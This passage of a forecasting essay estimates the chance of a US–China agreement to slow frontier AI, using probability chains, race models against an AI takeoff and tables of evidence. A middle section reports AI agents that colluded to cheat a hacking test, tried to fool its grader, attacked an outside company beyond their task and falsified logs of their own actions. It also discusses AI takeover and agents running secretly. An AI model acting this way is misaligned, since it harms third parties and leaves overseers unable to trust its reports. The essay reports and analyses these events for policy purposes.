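Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and thought people should trust such estimates less for that reason.

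Kaufman's broader defence is that businesses use the same method all the time. A company that wants to predict how many website visitors will buy something estimates the share that passes each step and multiplies those shares together. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. It also makes people think through what has to happen, which helps correct the common habit of expecting plans to go smoothly. And two examples, one about a technology nobody can yet test, are too few to show that the method usually fails.

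The business comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company can count thousands of visitors at each step, while nobody has ever seen a president seek an AI slowdown. But people also make mistakes when they don't break an event down. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a text by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that says people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. They start from the chance of a single step and don't lower it enough. For example, a plan with four steps that each have an 80% chance sounds likely to work, but all four steps succeed only 41% of the time.

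Adding other routes corrects one fault of the chain. Beijing might make the first offer, or the United States might regulate its own companies and find that China follows. If two such routes each had an independent 2% chance of success, they would raise the cautious case from 3% to about 7%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which adding routes makes the estimate too high. Suppose someone lists ten routes to a deal and gives each an independent 5% chance because anything lower seems dismissive. The total comes to 40%, but most of those routes would need Washington to change its mind in the same way, so they would tend to fail together.

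These problems are much smaller for a four-step chain than for a ten-step one. Its steps have to average 84% for the chain to reach 50%, and most people are willing to give estimates that high. It still helps to make a direct guess before multiplying. If the two answers differ greatly, at least one input or the guess is wrong, and you usually learn more by looking for the reason than by averaging the answers.

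### When one event moves several steps

The conditions matter most when a single event could change several steps at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shock, such as an AI escaping and doing visible damage, happens early enough for governments to act. Washington's interest, Beijing's consent and adequate verification each have a 20% chance without the shock and an 80% chance with it. Suppose also that the three steps are independent once we know whether the shock has happened.

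The chance that all three succeed is then

0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 15.4% + 0.6% = 16%.

Averaging each step before multiplying gives too low a probability. Each step has an overall chance of 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and 0.38³ is 5.5%. That is about a third of the true figure, even though all three averages are correct.

The chain gives the right answer if each later probability is raised to account for the earlier steps. Washington has a 38% chance of seeking a deal. If it does, the shock has probably happened, so Beijing's chance rises to 58%. If both want a deal, the shock has almost certainly happened, and the chance of adequate verification is 72%. Multiplying 0.38, 0.58 and 0.72 gives 16% again. Few people who started with 38% for all three would raise the last one to 72% by intuition, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky describes.

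In this example, more than 96% of the successes follow the shock. A forecaster would therefore do better to estimate the chance and effects of a shock directly than to argue over whether Beijing's average chance is 35% or 40%. The shock's timing matters just as much, because the shutdowns in the tabletop games usually came too late. If half of the shocks came too late to help, the 16% would fall to 8.4%.

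A shared cause can also lower the total. A war over Taiwan, which Kokotajlo mentions as something that could end a deal even if the war had nothing to do with AI, would make agreement, inspection and the deal's survival all less likely. Other causes push the steps in opposite directions. For example, the American lead might be equally likely to grow or shrink. If it grows, Washington has a 20% chance of wanting a deal and Beijing has a 60% chance. If it shrinks, the figures are reversed. The chance that both want a deal is then 12%, whereas multiplying their average chances of 40% gives 16%. Forecasters therefore need to say what the common cause is and which way it pushes each step, rather than simply add a bonus for correlation.

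### A deal in a race with the takeoff

The first step of the chain has a time limit hidden in it, since Washington has to act before the takeoff. Hazard rates make that limit explicit. Let a be the yearly rate at which a deal arrives and b the yearly rate at which the takeoff arrives, and assume that both stay constant and don't affect each other. Whenever one of the two finally happens, the odds that it is the deal are a to b, so

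P(deal comes first) = a / (a + b), where b = ln 2 / (median years to takeoff).

If the deal rate is 5% a year and the median time to the takeoff is two years, b is 0.347, and the chance that the deal comes first is 0.05 / 0.397, or about 13%. If the median is five years, the chance is a little over 26%.

| Yearly rate of agreement | Median takeoff in 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
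| 2% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 22.4% | 41.9% | 59.1% |

The same numbers recur because the probability depends only on the yearly rate of reaching an agreement multiplied by the median time available. Doubling either raises the probability by the same amount.

These figures cover Washington's interest and Beijing's consent together, so they replace the first two steps of the chain. Multiplying them by P(W) would count the time limit twice. With the cautious values for verification and durability (0.5 × 0.5), the 5% rate gives about 3% if the median is two years and 7% if it is five. With the hopeful values (0.8 × 0.7), the results are 7% and 15%.

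The time available may have shrunk a lot recently. Kokotajlo's median of the end of 2028 dates from the summer. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

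If the median is now one year instead of two, the chance that a deal comes first falls from 12.6% to 6.7%, even if the politics, and so the 5% rate, stay the same. Other people's dates vary widely. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. It also has a section on the many sceptics.

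Such dates are sensitive to small disagreements about growth rates, as a simple version of the AI Futures Project's own model shows. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that AI speeds up programmers by a factor of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. He expected AI to replace human programmers entirely at a factor of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. Neither figure is a date for the takeoff, because programming is only part of AI research.

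The August update also explains that these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. For the race, a forecaster needs a slightly different date, that of the takeoff if there is no deal but everything else can still happen. American regulation, a war that stopped chip production or a collapse in investment could each delay the takeoff, so a forecaster who expects any of them should use a later median than the AI Futures Project does.

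A forecaster who is unsure when takeoff will happen should average the resulting probabilities, not the rates, as with an uncertain risk of collapse. If median times to takeoff of one year and ten years are equally plausible, a 5% annual chance of a deal gives overall chances of 6.7% and 41.9%, which average 24%. Most of that 24% comes from the ten-year case, so even a forecaster who thinks takeoff is probably close may find that most of the chance of a deal comes from the possibility of a later takeoff.

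### Where the race model breaks down

Negotiations take time, but a constant rate allows a deal to take effect tomorrow. Suppose instead that no deal can take effect for two years, about as long as the quickest earlier agreements took, and that the 5% rate begins only then. If the median time to the takeoff is two years, there is a 50% chance that it comes during the wait, so the chance of a deal in time falls from 12.6% to 6.3%. With a median of five years, it falls from 26.5% to 20%. Kokotajlo also says that a company could make a breakthrough during the talks, which is one of his reasons for wanting American regulation to start first.

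The yearly rate of reaching a deal also varies with the political calendar. If it were 1% until a new president takes office in January 2029 and 10% afterwards, a median of one year until takeoff would leave about a 4% chance of a deal, compared with 6.7% at a steady 5% rate. The takeoff rate probably isn't steady either. In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to replace human programmers by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Those figures imply a yearly rate of about 27% until 2030 and 14% after that, presumably because if it hasn't happened by 2030, the problem was harder than it looked.

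The most doubtful assumption is that the two rates don't affect each other. Signs of an approaching takeoff may frighten governments into a deal. If the takeoff comes exactly two years from now, a constant rate of 5% a year gives a 9.5% chance of a deal first. If those signs raise the rate to 30% in the second year, the chance is 30%. But the same signs may convince leaders that they are close to winning, which would lower the rate as the takeoff approached.

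A chain is limited here because it treats wanting a deal (W) as a yes-or-no event. A mildly interested president and a terrified one would both count as seeking a deal, but they would accept very different inspections. Dividing W into weak and strong interest would help, though it would require more inputs that nobody can measure.

### Which inputs move the result most

The table below starts from a 5% yearly rate of agreement, a median of three years to the takeoff, a 65% chance of adequate verification and a 60% chance that the deal lasts. Together these give a combined probability of about 7%. Each row changes only one input. The starting values are again illustrations.

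| Input | Range | Chance of success | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to takeoff | 1 to 10 years | 2.6% to 16.3% | 6.2 |
| Yearly rate of agreement | 2% to 10% | 3.1% to 11.8% | 3.8 |
| Adequate verification | 50% to 80% | 5.3% to 8.5% | 1.6 |
| The deal lasts ten years | 50% to 70% | 5.8% to 8.1% | 1.4 |

The takeoff date matters most because informed people disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The yearly rate of agreement is second, and it has the least evidence behind it. A shared cause matters about as much, since the shock in the earlier example nearly tripled the answer. Verification matters less, partly because its probability is already 65% and can't double.

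The order depends on the ranges. Durability would move to third place if a forecaster thought the deal's yearly risk of collapse could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The deal's chance of lasting ten years would then range from 82% to 35%, and the combined probability from 9.5% to 4%. Dropping the ten-year requirement would raise the starting figure from 7% to nearly 12%, a larger change than any in the last two rows.

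## Revising the estimate, and what a low number implies for action

A single piece of news can change a forecaster's estimates of both the takeoff date and the yearly rate of agreement. In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI and a letter from AI company employees led Kokotajlo to revise his odds. His revision gives a rough idea of how far such news should move an estimate.

### The Hugging Face incident

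On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this system to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

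Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they cooperated to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly expected the grading program to read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 11 July this search led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the grading worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Some agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

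OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of the attack. They had far too many records to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the test. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

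Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that by about February 2027 the most capable agents will probably be able to keep running secretly inside an AI company. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the people who were reassured by how little harm the attack did are mistaken, because the first example of a growing danger is usually mild. The incident revealed that AI agents would attack an outside company unasked, and later agents will be better at it.

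### How far Kokotajlo moved

In late July Kokotajlo raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. The size of such a change is easier to judge in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if there will be a deal ÷ chance of the news if there won't)

The odds of Plan A rose from 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 to 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.220, so Kokotajlo treated the news as about 1.24 times as likely in worlds that reach the deal as in worlds that don't. That is weak evidence, equivalent to expecting such news in 50% of the worlds with a deal and 40% of the others. The odds of Plan D fell further, from 0.43 to 0.25, so he treated the news as about 1.7 times as likely in worlds that avoid an outright race as in worlds that don't.

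It is less clear which news Kokotajlo was responding to. In the Lawfare interview, Frazier attributed the revision to the Hugging Face incident. But Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a note in which Kokotajlo says he was responding largely to the employees' letter and also to other evidence from the previous two months. The factor of 1.24 therefore reflects the letter, the hack and everything else he had learned since his first estimates. He called the numbers "just my guesses".

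Plan D lost ten points, and only three of them went to Plan A. If the other seven went to plans in which the United States slows down without a deal, then by Lifland's figures the chance of avoiding an AI takeover rose by about 2.5 to 3 points. Roughly half of that gain comes from futures with no agreement with China.

### When policymakers become alarmed

Some researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point at which an audience is worried enough about extreme AI risks to make drastic measures possible. The audience might be the public, the staff of AI companies or the officials around a president, and each may reach that point at a different time. The term is broader than "warning shot" because the cause need not be an accident. It could also be a speech, a scientific result or a slow build-up of small worries. Even then, drastic measures may not happen, since leaders who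 start to take AI seriously may also start to see how much they could gain from it.

In July the AI companies came closer to a moment of alarm than the White House did. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports Sam Altman's remark that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Trump was still dismissing guardrails two months later. The AI Futures Project notes on its blog that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. But that subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so his testimony was not yet a sign of alarm among the most powerful politicians.

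The timing of the takeoff matters because negotiations take time. The table below shows the chance that successful talks finish before the takeoff, if the median time to takeoff is two years.

| Policymakers become alarmed | Talks take six months | Talks take two years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 84% | 50% |
| In one year | 59% | 35% |
| In two years | 42% | 25% |

A year's delay lowers the chance of cooperation about as much as adding a year to the talks. Alarm can also come too early and fade before a president is willing to act on it. Even then, it might produce laws and inspection tools that a later president could use.

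### Whether warning shots bring agreement

Supporters of a deal often expect a serious accident to produce one. The July incident led to some restraint. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI slowed a specific set of high-risk training and testing while it rebuilt its safeguards. The incident is less clearly responsible for the diplomacy that followed. The journalist Shakeel Hashim was already writing in late July that the dialogue between the United States and China should start in September, so officials had probably planned it before they knew about the hack.

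An accident can also make companies more secretive, since openness about a failure invites lawsuits and regulation, and governments get no warning from an incident that a company hides. Kokotajlo complained in early August that OpenAI was releasing only a few details at a time. OpenAI later shared more than a thousand full transcripts with the investigators and twice invited them back. Even so, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about what to write.

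A frightened government might take over the AI companies instead of negotiating. The reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post who doubted that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's outlook thinks this is the most likely response. American law already provides some of the authority to do this, and a takeover is a simpler campaign promise than a treaty. The reader adds that a government that really believed in superintelligence would never leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would not rule out a deal, because a president who controlled the research could stop it with an order. But a government project would probably be secret and partly military, which would make inspections harder to accept.

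The third danger is a faster race. Agents that can break into a well-defended company by accident could presumably do it on purpose, and a general might conclude that his country needs them first. People also tend to see a shock as support for what they already wanted. The head of Hugging Face, whose business benefits from freely downloadable models, used the attack to argue for more of them. The nuclear precedents are mixed, since the Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban but the destruction of Hiroshima led to an arms race.

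A shock should still usually raise a low estimate, because a low estimate has little room to fall. Suppose the chance of a deal is 10%, and a shock would raise it to 35% if leaders respond by cooperating and lower it to 5% if they respond by racing. The shock then lowers the estimate on average only if leaders are more than five times as likely to race as to cooperate.

Conversely, a quiet period should lower the estimate. In the earlier example, a useful shock had a 30% chance of happening, and the chance of agreement with adequate verification was 16%. That figure is a weighted average of 51% with the shock and under 1% without it. If half the available time passed with no shock, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

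### Signs that should move the estimate

A forecaster can judge how far a sign should move the estimate by asking how much more often it would appear in worlds that reach a deal than in worlds that don't. The factors below are rough judgements of that ratio. Each multiplies the odds of a deal, and the last column shows the result for someone who starts at 10%.

| Sign | Factor | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
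| Both governments open talks on limiting frontier AI | 4 | 31% |
| Either country lets the other's experts inspect a major data centre | 3 | 25% |
| An AI causes deaths or great damage, and both governments blame loss of control | 2 | 18% |
| Congress caps the compute that companies may use for research | 1.5 | 14% |
| Both governments pay for verification devices on a large scale | 1.5 | 14% |
| The incident channel gets staff and published alert thresholds | 1.2 | 12% |
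| More AI companies endorse a slowdown | 1.1 | 11% |
| The trade truce ends and the AI dialogue stops | 0.7 | 7% |
| The US government takes over frontier research and classifies it | 0.6 | 6% |
| AI does nearly all AI research and no talks have begun | 0.5 | 5% |
| War breaks out over Taiwan | 0.3 | 3% |

The first factor can be checked against history. Past attempts by leading powers to restrain a new technology succeeded perhaps 20 to 33% of the time, so an estimate of about 31% once serious talks begin is reasonable but optimistic. Statements by companies get a small factor because several companies have already made them, and a forecaster who expected more should barely revise the estimate when they come.

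Forecasters can't multiply the factors for every sign, because one event often produces several signs. The hack made the employees' letter more persuasive, the letter prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse it, and Altman talked about pacing AI development in the same weeks. Someone who treated the hack, the letter and the endorsements as independent, each with a factor of 1.24, would raise Kokotajlo's 15% to about 25% instead of 18%. The right factor for the letter is how much more likely it was in worlds with a deal than in worlds without one, given that the hack had already happened. Kokotajlo's own revision isn't further evidence for anyone who has already accounted for the same news.

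Some events push the estimate in both directions. The July incident showed that governments may become worried sooner, and that AI agents were more capable than many people had thought. If it raised the yearly rate of agreement from 5% to 7% but cut the median time to the takeoff from three years to two, the chance that a deal comes first would fall slightly in the race model described earlier, from 18% to 17%.

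### Where effort would do the most good

How people should respond to a low estimate depends on how much they can change the chance of cooperation and how much good that would do. Greenblatt (2025) estimates the takeover risk at 45% under his Plan D (a small safety team inside a company) and 7% under Plan A. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore cut the total risk by 0.38 percentage points (0.01 × (45 − 7)).

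Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D, and his numbers show why. He gave Plan D a 45% chance, so work that cut its risk by a tenth, or 4.5 points, would cut the total risk by about 2 points (0.45 × 4.5). Getting the same benefit through Plan A would mean moving 5.3 points of probability to it from Plan D, more than doubling Plan A's 5% chance. He emphasised what company employees and leaders can do because a safety team can make a model easier to monitor without persuading any president. He thought building political will should be the priority only in Plan E, in which almost nobody tries to make AI safe.

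This still holds with newer figures. Greenblatt's 2026 estimate gives Plan D a 28% chance, so safety work that cut Plan D's danger by a tenth would lower the overall takeover risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Plan A puts the takeover risk under its own proposal at 19 to 30%, so each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.15 to 0.26 points. Matching the safety work would still take a shift of five to eight points.

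The comparison assumes that the two kinds of work are equally easy, and nobody knows whether they are. It also leaves out the value of being prepared. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change comes only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that leaders become alarmed in time, and that a finished plan with working inspection tools would raise the chance of a deal then from 30% to 40%. Preparation would add three percentage points to the overall chance of a deal, which would reduce risk by about 1.1 points on Greenblatt's 2025 figures. A gain of that size is sufficient to support the AI Futures Project's description of Plan A as plausible enough to aim for.

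A commenter in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* goes further and would put most effort into unlikely futures in which political will suddenly appears. That makes sense for someone who thinks the other futures are nearly hopeless, but Greenblatt puts humans' chance of avoiding takeover above 50% even under Plan D.

Some work helps whether or not countries reach a deal. Reliable records of what AI agents do would help a company catch the next unauthorised attack, and foreign inspectors would need the same records to check compliance with a deal. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that companies publicly support a coordinated slowdown, lobby for it and have a team work out the details. It advises against a company stopping alone, arguing that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10% and deprive the cause of an influential supporter.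 The AI Futures Project has also broadened its work, publishing tentative proposals for American regulation less than a month after it released Plan A.

### Whether a low forecast discourages cooperation

Publishing a low estimate could make cooperation less likely. Donors may move their money elsewhere, officials may decide that working on a negotiation would waste their careers, and each government may assume the other will refuse to cooperate. In the stag hunt, that assumption is reason enough to race.

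Forecasters who think a deal is unlikely can still recommend one, as Kokotajlo does. They also have a practical reason not to inflate their estimates. Suppose the true chance of a deal is 8% plus a fifth of whatever figure forecasters publish. An honest forecaster would say 10%, because 8% + 0.2 × 10% = 10%. Publishing 20% to encourage people would raise the true chance only to 12%. This would help at first, but the forecast would be eight points too high. People who relied on it would prepare too little for a race, and officials who discovered the exaggeration would have less reason to believe the next warning.

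Better information about what others would accept can encourage cooperation without anyone having to exaggerate. Hashim thinks the employees' letter was mainly meant to show everyone that many people at rival companies would slow down if the others did. Protesters outside the companies' offices have likewise asked chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does. Executives give up little by promising this when a deal is unlikely, and the promise gives competitors a reason to raise their estimates of one another's willingness to pause.

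Forecasters can do something similar by publishing conditional probabilities. A 10% chance of a deal may mostly reflect doubt that Washington will ever propose one, but readers can mistake it for the chance that China would accept. Even the cautious case in the earlier chain gave Beijing a 40% chance of agreeing if Washington seriously sought a deal. A president could reasonably make an offer at those odds, because the United States would not have to slow down until China had accepted and let inspectors in.
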